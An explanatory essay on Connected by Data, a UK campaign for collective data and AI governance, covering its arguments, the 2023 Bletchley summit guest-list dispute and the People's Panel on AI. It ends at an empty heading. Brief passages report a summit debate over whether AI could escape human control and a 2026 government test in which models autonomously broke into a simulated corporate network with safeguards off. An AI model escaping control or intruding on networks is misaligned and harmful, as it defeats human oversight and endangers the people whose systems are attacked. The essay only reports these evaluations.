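# Connected by Data: participatory data and AI governance in the UK

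## The campaign and its case for deciding about data collectively

Connected by Data is a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a powerful say in decisions about data and artificial intelligence (AI). Jeni Tennison founded it in 2022, after serving as chief executive of the Open Data Institute, which works with companies and governments on how they share and look after data. The campaign's central idea is collective data governance, in which people decide as a group, or through representatives, how organisations may collect, use and share data, instead of each person giving or refusing consent alone.

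Data protection law starts from the individual. The *data subject* is the identifiable living person whom a piece of personal data is about. *Consent* is that person's agreement to a particular use of the data, which in practice mostly means ticking a box or clicking on a banner. Consent is one of several lawful grounds, and an organisation may instead rely, for instance, on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the individual's interest in privacy. A *deliberative panel*, which comes from democratic practice rather than law, is a group of members of the public who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The organisers usually choose them by lottery to reflect the population.

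### A small organisation with an end date

Tennison held leadership roles at the Open Data Institute for nine years, according to Connected by Data's *Jeni Tennison*, her staff profile, and left at the end of 2021. In the foreword to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2022-23*, she wrote that she wanted to fill a gap, as many academics and think tanks argued for more public participation in data governance but nobody was campaigning to make it happen. Connected by Data began work in March 2022. Companies House's *Company Overview for CONNECTED BY DATA LTD (13896309)* lists it as a private company limited by guarantee, incorporated on 5 February 2022, so it has no shareholders. Its articles add charitable objectives and an asset lock, which stops its assets from passing into private hands.

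The first large funder was the Shuttleworth Foundation, whose fellowship paid for Tennison's time and contributed $275,000 to the organisation up to February 2024. Connected by Data's *About us* also lists $250,000 over 18 months from the Omidyar Network, $140,000 for a year from Luminate and £125,000 for a year from the Mohn Westlake Foundation. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) wrote that Shuttleworth had closed a year earlier than she had hoped and that the other three funders had since moved on. Newer funding includes money from the Ford Foundation for a programme with education unions.

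Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2023–24* lists income of £325,000 in 2022/23 and £611,000 in 2023/24. Income fell to £446,000 in 2024/25, made up of £359,000 in grants and £87,000 in sales, according to its *Annual Report 2024–25*. Costs that year were £438,000, mostly for staff. These figures come from the organisation's own summaries, and the accounts it filed with Companies House for the year to March 2024 were unaudited and abridged. Most of the public information about the campaign's influence also comes from its own reports and blog, so it should be read with the same caution.

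Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* lists four core staff, all part time. One of them, head of campaigns Adam Cantwell-Corn, has spent three days a week since October 2025 at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

From the start Tennison gave the organisation a maximum life of three to five years. In 2021 the pandemic had made sensitive data about health and travel a public matter, and she expected the problem to look different by 2026. It did. ChatGPT came out in the campaign's first year and shifted the debate towards generative AI. An end date also let her fit the organisation to the money available instead of seeking funding to keep it going. Tennison concedes that some funders turned it down because it would not outlive their grant. In August 2026 it was still undecided whether the organisation would close in 2027. Emily Macaulay, who runs its operations,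 wrote in *Weeknotes* that the board would consider a proposal the following month on ending or "regenerating" it (Macaulay, 2026).

### The argument of 2022

Tennison begins *Why this?*, the essay that launched the campaign, with the fact that data about one person is very often data about others. Her example is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but Facebook at that time also let the quiz app collect data about their friends, and Facebook later said that up to 87 million people had been affected. Even if every quiz-taker had read the terms carefully and made a sensible choice, their friends would have been no better protected.

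The same thing happens without any scandal. A DNA test reveals something about the relatives of the person who takes it, and other people's purchases change what Amazon shows a shopper. *We need a more collective approach to data governance* (Tennison, 2022) gives the example of a bank loan. Lenders used to look mainly at the applicant's own record, but now they predict what the applicant will do from what similar people did.

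Tennison next turns to harm. Someone who asks for an insurance quote sees only their own price, so if the insurer's model charges members of a minority more, the pattern appears only when somebody compares many customers. Tennison adds that such harms fall most heavily on people whom society already marginalises, and concludes that those communities must have a say. Her account of the harm is hard to dispute, but the conclusion needs more support than she gives it there, because a regulator with access to the insurer's records could also find the pattern without consulting anyone.

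Tennison also argues that consent fails. *The Myth of Individual Control*, a 2021 paper by Kröger, Lutz and Ullrich that she relies on, lists the obstacles: people lack time and knowledge, the processing is complex and opaque, companies design their screens to steer the answer, and people cannot negotiate the terms of services they depend on. Tennison, a data specialist with a PhD in AI, reports that when she tried to set up an email account, she could not work out what her choices about Google's "smart features" would mean for the people she wrote to or for Google's hold on the market. She compares this to food safety, where people may decide for themselves whether to lick a bowl of raw cookie dough but are not expected to check their vegetable balls for plastic, because regulation does that.

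The comparison with food safety is a good one because it shows why some decisions should not rest with individuals, but it is slightly awkward for her argument. Food safety depends largely on inspectors, laboratories and expert agencies, and few people want a citizens' assembly to set permitted levels of salmonella. To argue that communities should decide because individuals cannot, she also needs to show why experts and officials are not enough, and the launch essay hardly does so.

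The essay does explain why collective approaches had not caught on. Tennison thought the field lacked compelling narratives, because no collective slogan could match the instant appeal of "you own your data". It also lacked practical techniques, which would have to range from parliamentary decisions through citizens' juries (a kind of deliberative panel) to surveys cheap enough for a small firm. Finally, there were no legal obligations, so an organisation could convene a jury, hear something inconvenient and carry on as before.

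The minutes of a September 2025 board meeting, Macaulay (2025), in *Governance Board*, record that three years' experience had shown the first of these to be "a difficult message to campaign around". The issues were complex, and people still needed persuading that public engagement was worth doing at all, let alone on data. The board thought the campaign had achieved the most on practice. It also saw no current funding for the campaigning that nobody else seemed likely to take over.

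### Other people's data: Viljoen and the exam grades of 2020

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed the first step of this argument more fully in the paper *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*. Tennison takes from it that organisations now process data about each of us according to how it relates to data about people like us, so rules for data must take account of groups and of people who supplied no data but are still affected. On this view, regulation must cover both a company's dealings with the person it collects data from and that person's relation to all the strangers the company will sort using the same data.

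England's A-level grades in 2020 show how this works. The pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, so the regulator Ofqual calculated grades instead. For most subjects, its model combined teachers' rankings of that year's pupils with the school's results from earlier years. An excellent pupil at a school with a poor record could therefore get a lower grade because of how earlier pupils had done.

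None of the individual protections would have helped her. Her own data could be perfectly accurate. She could have had every right to see it, correct it and withhold it, and the numbers that pulled her grade down would still have been about somebody else. (This is why the campaign came to speak of decision subjects, people whom an automated decision significantly affects, whether or not it used data about them.)

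Pupils protested, and within a week of results day the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' assessments. According to Global Government Forum's *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector*, the protests also led to the shelving of other AI projects in education, out of anxiety about public trust. The relational theory therefore fits the case very well as a diagnosis. The case is a less clear argument for new forms of public participation, because ministers corrected the error through ordinary politics, out of fear of angry families. By then universities had already turned applicants away. Hearing from pupils and teachers earlier might have spared everyone that week, but the episode cannot show whether it would have.

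### The rival view: own your data

Many people drew the opposite lesson from Cambridge Analytica and argued that individuals should own their data. Tennison quotes the musician will.i.am ("we need to own our data") and the *Financial Times* ("privacy rights require data ownership").

Ownership offers a direct answer to the scandal from which Tennison starts. If the data about a person were that person's property, a friend who took a quiz would have had no right to give it away. Owners could also refuse to share their data, change their minds, take it to a competitor or ask for a share of the profit. They could do so without waiting for a collective decision, which matters most to people in a minority, since a community may vote to share medical records that one member has good reason to keep private. Tennison partly concedes this. She writes that people like privacy controls partly because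 they do not trust others to decide in their interest, and that any collective body would have to earn that trust through transparency, outside scrutiny, routes of appeal and redress.

She objects to the ownership view mainly because of what she thinks it leads to. Money and effort go into personal data stores that people manage individually. Companies start paying people for their data, and privacy becomes a luxury for those who can afford not to sell. A million owners, each bargaining alone with a very large company, have less power than they would together.

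These are predictions, and a defender of ownership could answer some of them with better rules for the market. But no such rule would solve the problem with the exam grades, because a pupil who owned all the data about herself would have received the same grade. Ownership also works badly where data is about two people at once, as with a message, a friendship or a genome, because two owners hold conflicting rights over the same thing. It protects people reasonably well against having their data taken, but poorly against inference from other people's data, and most modern systems work by inference.

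The two camps are closer in practice than the launch essay implies. Tennison wanted individuals to keep making their own choices, within bounds set by communities. In 2023–24 Connected by Data published a joint paper with partners including MyData Global, which promotes people's control over their own personal data. *In This Together* describes how campaigners could use individual rights and collective governance side by side.

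### Is democracy the right remedy?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more damaging objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. He accepts that the harms are collective but denies that public participation is the solution. Tennison discussed the paper at some length in *Weeknotes* from July 2022.

In her account of the paper, Himmelreich holds that democracy is needed only to fill legitimacy gaps, which arise roughly where somebody exercises power over others without adequate standing. These gaps come from the governments and companies that use data and AI, not from the technology itself. A benefits office that treats claimants unjustly through software would probably have done so with paper files, and a public vote on the software would not change the office. On this view, campaigners who want to democratise AI are trying to democratise the wrong thing. They should ask for more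 public power over everything institutions do, and should mostly strengthen existing institutions instead of putting each technical decision to a popular vote.

Tennison largely agreed, and admitted that she had been using several words interchangeably. She then defined them more strictly. *Collective* governance takes account of the interests of society as a whole, including effects on equality or the environment, and not only those of individuals or powerful organisations. *Democratic* governance is about who holds power over the decision. *Participatory* describes how far people take part, from a brief chance to object up to designing the outcome together, and *deliberative* describes how thoughtfully they weigh the evidence. A referendum, for example, can be highly participatory but barely deliberative.

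Tennison accepts that a committee of experts could govern data collectively, in the sense of weighing everyone's interests. She argues for democracy on the grounds that technocratic decisions would lack legitimacy and trust, a premise missing from the food comparison. Her case therefore depends on whether data and AI create legitimacy gaps of their own, and she argues that there are three.

The first is surveillance on a scale that would be unthinkable, practically and morally, if people had to do it. This seems right, because so large an increase in scale changes the nature of the power. Her second is that automated systems lack humanity. They handle unusual lives badly and cannot respond with compassion. Himmelreich could reasonably answer that human bureaucracies also force people into fixed categories, and that the natural remedy for someone a system has misjudged is an appeal to a competent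 human being, which requires no community decision. Her third is that checks on human decision-makers developed over centuries and have had no time to adapt to systems so fast and opaque. That may well be true, but updating the old checks would solve the problem, and Himmelreich recommends very nearly that.

She also makes a tactical argument. A new data system gives people an opportunity to demand a say in an institution that would otherwise never have offered one, much as digital projects have often led to wider reorganisation. Starting with data would be sensible even if Himmelreich is right about the true source of the injustice.

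The campaign's position survives in a reduced form. Himmelreich does not appear to contest its claim that decisions about data must weigh collective interests. Its claim that affected communities should hold power over those decisions stands for mass surveillance but looks weaker elsewhere, at least until somebody shows that participation gets better or more trusted results than a well-run regulator would. This is harder to show because participation and deliberation both use up resources, as Tennison acknowledges. She gave ground on institutions in theory, but held that some new ones, such as data trusts and cooperatives, would still be necessary. The campaign's later work is closer to Himmelreich's view. By its own account, it spent 2025–26 working mostly with bodies that already had power or members: government departments, trade unions and a large housing association.

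### The people on the receiving end

The 2022 argument was that the person who clicks "agree" is not the only one to bear the consequences. By late 2026 Tennison was applying it to AI models, where the person who decides to use one is often not the one who has to live with its output. Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services* (2026), a post she published in November, observes that most discussion of AI adoption takes the side of the person who controls the tool, such as the manager with a full inbox, the probation officer taking notes or the student with an essay to draft. Tennison focuses on the colleague, the prisoner and the lecturer affected by its use.

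She describes a conference that listed her as a speaker without asking her. The organisers' apology was polite and complete, but she lost trust in them when she realised that an AI model had written it. Yet she would not have minded a chatbot when she booked an eye appointment, because she only wanted the appointment. Research she cites describes a similar "AI preference paradox", in which people rate AI-written replies as better and say they feel more heard by them, but generally choose to receive the worse message from a human. Other studies have found the same pattern in patients reading messages from their doctors and in people seeking consolation.

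How far this applies to public services depends on the service. *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, from the University of Exeter, describes a study of permit applications in which human involvement raised acceptance, but the technology's cost and accuracy appeared to sway respondents more. This does not contradict Tennison, since a permit is much closer to an eye appointment than to an apology, but it does mean that "people want a human" is too broad a finding to base policy on.

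This evidence also does not fully support the campaign's remedy of deciding collectively. The studies measure what individuals prefer, and individual rights could satisfy many of those preferences, such as a right to be told that a message came from AI or to ask for a person. The case for collective decisions is stronger where people cannot switch to another service. A patient who dislikes an optician's chatbot can find another optician, but a prisoner cannot choose another probation service, and one prisoner's objection is unlikely to affect which note-taking software that service buys.

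## The dispute over who was invited to the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted governments and AI companies to agree on the dangers of AI and begin managing them together. Connected by Data holds that the people who live with a technology should help make decisions about it, so it considered the guest list as important as the talks.

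The summit focused on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) identified two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using a model to plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where an advanced system no longer acts as people intend. The organisers planned for about 100 participants.

The summit went well by the government's own standards. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint declaration, and leading companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Britain announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to do such testing. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill judged that Sunak had met his aims, though they were narrow.

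### The open letter

Two days before the summit opened, Connected by Data, the TUC and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, released an open letter to Sunak calling the event "a missed opportunity". The signatories included international union federations, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Liberty, and technology groups such as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The Open Data Institute, which Tennison used to run, signed too.

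The campaign's press release, Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, first describes the signatories as more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" and a few lines later as more than 100 civil society organisations. Only the first description can be right, because individuals also signed. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* names two of them: Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, and Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council.

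Accounts also differ on whether the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was itself a signatory. The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* names it as one. The press releases from Connected by Data and the TUC mention only "individuals associated to" it. The coordinators collected the signatures, and the Institute was an official partner for the events before the summit, so the British Safety Council probably shortened the description too far.

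The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also thought the agenda focused too much on remote "existential risks" from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they wrote, employers were firing people by algorithm, lenders were profiling applicants by postcode, and a handful of large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

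The guest list and the agenda were separate problems. The government could have invited the TUC to a discussion of bioweapons, or discussed automated dismissals with only companies.

### Who got in

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who helped plan the summit as Sunak's representative, said the guest list was short because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he also said the only companies there would be those building the most powerful models, so that others could scrutinise them properly.

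The signatories wrote their letter without seeing the guest list. A week earlier, Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023) reported that the science department had refused to name the guests, saying that governments do not normally confirm attendees so early. The list was public by 31 October, the day after the letter.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 120 organisations: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 foreign governments and 7 multilateral organisations. About 150 representatives attended. On these numbers, the TUC's claim in its press release that the government excluded civil society was unfair. The letter's phrase, "selective and limited", was more careful and more accurate.

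However, the figure of 46 makes the government look more inclusive than it was. At least 17 of the entries are universities or parts of universities. Two others are the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that Clifford chaired, and the research arm of Cohere, an AI company also listed under industry. Several of the rest, such as the Future of Life Institute, are known mainly for their work on extreme risks. The list also includes critics, among them AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation, which had both backed the letter. It includes no trade union and none of the three organisations that had coordinated the letter.

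The industry list includes Sony, Salesforce, Samsung and the trade body techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models in 2023. If the organisers could make exceptions for them, they could have made room for one union official, even in a small venue. Start-ups and their investors had a similar complaint. The Next Web (2023) quoted one venture capitalist who was disappointed by the focus on big technology companies.

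The government's better defence was that it had left unions out because of the summit's subject. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former head of the TUC, had asked whether ministers would invite the TUC. In an answer dated 26 October, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2023), the minister Viscount Camrose replied that the summit was not about the labour market or workers' rights. He thanked the unions for their analysis and said he looked forward to talking to them afterwards, but did not directly answer O'Grady's question.

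### Whether those affected should set the agenda

The organisers argued that other bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Council of Europe and Britain's own regulators, were already dealing with the risks that AI could discriminate, mislead or destroy jobs, and that a new summit should not repeat their work. This argument is reasonable, because a first meeting that has to include both the United States and China is more likely to produce results if it has one subject.

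They also pointed to a good deal of consultation. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) describes 24 events with partners that included the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. Hundreds of people took part, and some raised concerns about bias, disinformation and job losses. But the government asked for views only after it had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September, so participants could comment on the agenda but had no hand in setting it. The organisers wrote that frontier safety was "not merely a question for academics and technical experts", but they offered the general public only a question session on X, another on LinkedIn and a livestream of the speeches.

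How much this matters depends on who counts as affected. Workers have an obvious claim to be heard first on automated dismissal. But an engineered pathogen would affect everybody, so the campaign's principle gives unions no special right to help decide how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge. A minister could reasonably say that elected governments were at the summit to represent everyone.

It does give them a claim over the earlier decision about what AI safety would cover. That decision determined which harms would be covered by a new institute, an international scientific report and a series of further summits, and which would stay with existing bodies. Clifford himself told MPs a week later that bias counted as a safety risk (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The government also promised that its new institute would look at social harms such as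 bias as well as extreme dangers. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. Workers and claimants thus lost the promised work on bias, which nobody had been at Bletchley to defend for them.

How well the signatories themselves represented the public is also open to question. Open Rights Group's Abby Burke said that they represented the interests of millions of people, and the International Trade Union Confederation alone had 191 million members, but probably few of those members had seen the letter. Union leaders, unlike most charity leaders, are elected directly or indirectly, but inviting the TUC would still have brought in another professional advocate. Connected by Data partly met this objection by convening the People's Panel on AI, a group of ordinary members of the public who gave their verdict on the summit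 that week.

### How remote were the risks?

The agenda was broader than the letter implied. Four of the first day's eight roundtables dealt with risks, including one on AI's effects on society, such as crime, elections and inequality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) records that this roundtable concluded governments should involve a wide cross section of citizens in how AI is used. The summit still emphasised frontier AI. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, complained in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out the harm done to data labellers, the workers who prepare training data for models.

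In 2023 it was reasonable to call the worst dangers remote. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build one that escaped human control, though nobody could rule it out. Participants in the roundtable on misuse thought the best models made attacks only slightly easier for unskilled people. Sunak said nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction yet.

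Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and broadly defended the summit. But in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he drew a historical parallel that supported its critics. He wrote that governments had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had given too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that talk of extinction could divert effort in the same way.

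The parallel looks weaker three years later. In April 2026 a model became the first to beat the AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error had given them extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-run bank. But cyber attacks were among the dangers that led the organisers to call the summit, and models in 2023 could do nothing like this. Clifford had told MPs that he rejected the division into short-term and long-term risks, because twelve months is a long time in AI. He was right about cyber attacks, and the signatories were wrong to call the danger "remote".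 The cyber results do not settle whether AI could threaten human survival, which is still disputed.

The signatories were also right that AI was already causing other harms. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found bias by age, disability and nationality in software it used to select benefit claims for fraud checks. The department said that officials still made the final decisions. At the time of the summit, ARTICLE 19, a free expression group that backed the letter's complaints, objected that ministers were pressing police to double their use of facial recognition on stored images. Two years later the Home Office acknowledged that the software police used for such searches had produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people in tests. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled, in a case that British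 drivers helped to bring, that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated means with little real human review.

Both sets of risks were real, and the disagreement was over how to divide limited attention between them. The signatories wrote that successfully tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". Seven organisations and five individuals at the summit signed the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, which similarly argues that a society without the laws and institutions to deal with today's problems will be unprepared for tomorrow's. One of the seven was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, so the two camps were closer than the press made them look.

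The claim is about half right. The powers a regulator needs to demand records from a lender, order independent tests and impose fines would also be useful against a developer of frontier models. Rules on who pays when a system causes damage would carry over too. The technical work carries over much less. An audit of a benefits algorithm doesn't show whether a model can plan a cyber attack, and Clifford pointed out that testing for the most serious threats takes knowledge that only national security agencies have. A government that had acted only on the letter would have had better regulators by 2026, but would probably have known much less about what the models could do.

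### What the letter changed

The letter got a lot of attention for something three organisations had put together. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), the campaign's own record, lists 49 entries, including the *Financial Times*, the BBC's evening news and two international news agencies, though several entries are copies of a single Associated Press story. Malay Mail (2023) carried an agency report that told readers in Malaysia about British unions' objections to the guest list, but it covered the letter only in two short paragraphs at the end.

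The letter's effect on policy is harder to find. The government does not seem to have published a reply, and Camrose answered O'Grady four days before the letter came out. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier. This is close to what the signatories had asked for, but critics at the summit were making the same case, and the roundtable on society was already on the programme before the letter was published.

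The campaign did get a reply to another open letter, in 2025. In June that year the government announced £187 million for digital skills and AI education, aimed mainly at students and workers. Tim Davies of Connected by Data drafted the letter, *Critical AI literacy for all* (Davies, 2025), in response, working with academics and other campaigners. Its 70 signatories wanted everyone, including parents, older people and marginalised communities, to have the chance to learn how AI affects society as well as how to use it, with teaching materials independent of technology companies. Most signatories worked in universities or the voluntary sector, but a few were members of the public who had taken part in the campaign's earlier work. Connected by Data thinks this learning has to come before participation, because people can hardly share in decisions about systems they have had no chance to understand.

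Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, replied on 28 August, agreeing with much of the argument and promising that officials would arrange a meeting. Davies (2025) reproduced her letter in *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens*. A government reshuffle followed. Davies (2026) reported in *Digital Skills* that by February 2026 no meeting had taken place despite reminders, and he thought the government's new AI Skills Hub fell far short of what was needed. He and several of the original signatories launched a second letter. Tennison had warned in 2022 that without legal obligations an organisation could listen politely and carry on as before, which is how the government treated her own campaign.

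### Later summits

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including Britain's, and three multilateral organisations, compared with 28 and seven at Bletchley. France held a broader event in Paris in February 2025, but as it opened Amnesty International (2025) was still urging governments not to put corporate interests ahead of the people whom AI harms most. India's summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the most open, with a public exhibition and a large programme of side events. This answers part of the complaint about a "closed door event", but exhibition visitors have no say in what governments agree.

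In July 2026, Connected by Data and a coalition of researchers and non-profits ran a booth at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva that is separate from the series begun at Bletchley. They used it to call for a "Citizens' Track", a formal place for the public in international talks on AI. The team had about eight weeks to prepare, and the University of Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence provided the main support. More than 12,000 people attended the summit.

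Macaulay reports in Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) that the team gained mailing list subscribers, promises of new case studies and a few potentially useful conversations. She considers it a success that they took their message to people who would never have sought out a side event on participation. But most of those people were promoting AI products, looking for jobs or working for charities, and the government delegates the team most wanted to reach came past only occasionally. A few visitors mistook the "Citizens' Track" for software that tracks people's citizenship status.

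## The People's Panel on AI and whether public deliberation changes decisions

While ministers and executives met at Bletchley for the AI summit, 11 members of the public spent four days in London forming a view of AI and of the summit itself. Connected by Data had put together this deliberative panel, the People's Panel on AI, in six weeks. The panel followed the AI Fringe, a separate series of public events, in London and elsewhere, that ran alongside the summit. Connected by Data wanted to show that people with no background in AI could contribute usefully to policy. It also hoped that people with power would act on the panel's recommendations, but this proved much harder to achieve.

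### How the panel worked

The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, chose the panel's members at random. Tennison and Davies write in *Let’s give people power over AI* that the selection reflected the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity and familiarity with AI, and the region, deprivation level and rural or urban character of the areas where people lived. The members included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

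Davies wrote in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that the panel had 12 members, but only 11 took part. The Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science and the Public, one of the funders, describes the members as 12 people from across the UK, while the campaign's bulletins say they came from across England.

Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public dialogues, facilitated the discussions. Its notice, *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), lists four supporters: the Mozilla Foundation, the Kavli Centre, the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery at Cambridge, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. Mozilla was the main funder, and the Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation.

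On the first day, Tuesday 31 October, members talked about the AI they already lived with, such as smart speakers and social media feeds, then went to the British Library to hear speakers including Nick Clegg of Meta. On Wednesday they tried generative AI tools and talked one to one with scientists. Davies (2023) records in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* that members asked at a Fringe session that day whether everyone was "approaching this the wrong way around", since the discussion began with technology instead of what is good for society.

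On Thursday they watched recordings from the summit and questioned four experts, including an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). They ended the day by writing a "postcard from the future" about life in 2028 if AI goes well (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). They hoped for cheaper transport, better cancer research and less time in front of screens. They drafted their recommendations on Friday morning and presented them that afternoon to people from industry, government, universities and charities.

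The organisers asked the panel members to summarise what they had learned, judge it against their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in future decisions about AI, and make recommendations.

### What the members wanted

Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists seven recommendations:

1. a global governing body for AI, made up of citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the global south included;
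2. a British system of AI governance that puts citizens at the heart of decisions, with experts supplying the evidence;
3. efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home and at work, covering its risks as well as its opportunities;
4. training to help people work alongside AI, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into;
5. a continued national conversation about AI, including keeping the panel going;
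6. an inclusive effort to describe a life in which AI serves human needs;
7. transparency at all times from everyone involved.

Members illustrated the last of these with a "black box flight recorder" for AI models. An aircraft's recorder runs on every flight, but investigators normally read it only after something goes wrong. Similarly, an AI company would keep a tamper-proof record of what happened inside its systems. It could keep the record private to protect its trade secrets, but would have to hand it over after a failure.

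The members wanted companies to share the record "openly" at that point. The promise is narrower in the campaign's edited account of the panel, in the AI Fringe's closing report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, where the record would go to investigators and inquiries when that is in the public interest. Neither version specifies what the recorder would log or who could order a company to open it. This is still probably the most usable idea on the list, because a regulator could begin drafting a rule from it.

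The panel also reviewed the week's events. Members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration recognised the importance of AI safety and that speakers had compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, which already have safety systems. They welcomed the attention to jobs, education, elections and the creative industries. They had wanted to hear more about climate change, the power of technologists, how citizens should be involved, and the harm AI was already doing, particularly through social media. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

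The campaign's open letter had complained that the summit was too concerned with remote dangers, but the panel members wanted more on both present and catastrophic harms. This suggests that the organisers did not steer them very hard on this point.

Hopkins Van Mil's summary of the discussions also included some red lines. Members did not want AI to deepen inequality, abuse personal data or replace people in critical roles such as judge and juror, according to Davies in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*.

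### From fear to hope

Tennison and Davies write that the members mainly felt fear at the start, and that this eased as they learned what AI could not do. On the second day ChatGPT wrongly named Boris Johnson as prime minister, because its training data stopped in January 2022. It then looked less like magic and more like a tool with faults. A facilitator said, "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Tennison and Davies think that when companies present AI as too new and complex for outsiders to judge, people feel that it is done to them.

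This is plausible, but the published evidence from the panel is mostly impressions and quotations. A facilitator quoted in the AI Fringe report said that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, and one member told the organisers on the second evening that they were still on the fence.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, measured how participants' attitudes changed in a later deliberation about a government AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* reports that participants' comfort with AI in public services rose by 12%, and their trust in the public sector to use AI responsibly rose by 11%.

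However, hope based on a technology's limits may not last. Chatbots can now search the web, so the exercise with the prime minister would no longer work. In 2026, Connected by Data reported, based partly on deliberations it had run, that a significant proportion of people object to AI so strongly that they avoid it and even shun those who use it.

The argument is also awkward for a campaign to make. On the panel's first day, Davies criticised the government for implying that publicity about AI's benefits could overcome public scepticism. A company that only wanted people to accept its product might pay for a deliberation that made them more hopeful. Tennison and Davies would answer that they mean hope that comes from having some control over how AI is used. The members had no such control, though by Friday they may have felt closer to having it.

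### What 11 people can show

In its later reflections on the panel, Connected by Data claimed that the results "prove" the public can understand AI quickly and at relatively little cost. One panel is enough to show that this is possible, since people who knew little about AI on Tuesday gave a coherent set of recommendations on Friday. Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil had worried that six weeks' preparation would be too little for good deliberation, but afterwards she wanted to use "lightning deliberation" in other work, though she was judging her own company's project.

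A panel of 11 is too small to measure public opinion. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, and about three in ten such samples would include nobody from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. The Sortition Foundation could correct for this by balancing age, region and the other traits on its list, but not for unlisted traits, such as willingness to spend four days in London discussing AI. The AI Fringe report acknowledges that no one group can speak for the entire public and that the members did not agree on everything.

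The programme also limited the panel. Members heard many speakers booked by the Fringe, whose partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Workday as well as charities, and they followed the summit itself by video. More importantly, they were reviewing a week of events rather than settling a particular question for a minister or regulator, which probably explains why most of their recommendations are so general. Members did not have to choose between funding regulators and funding training, or say what they would give up for a global governing body. Connected by Data now advises that deliberation works best on a specific issue or tool.

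The organiser may also have influenced the recommendations. Connected by Data campaigns for public participation, and three of the panel's seven recommendations ask for citizens to have a bigger part in governing or discussing AI. One of them asks for the panel to continue. An outside facilitator and an independent evaluator make deliberate steering less likely, but people who have just spent an absorbing week with hosts who believe in participation are quite likely to recommend more of it.

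Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield found a related problem when she and a colleague reviewed 320 pieces of evidence on public attitudes to AI. She reports in *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* that researchers who like AI tend to find that the public likes it, while critics tend to find that the public is worried. The review didn't cover attitudes to participation, but there is no obvious reason to expect research on those to be different.

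### Should such a panel have power?

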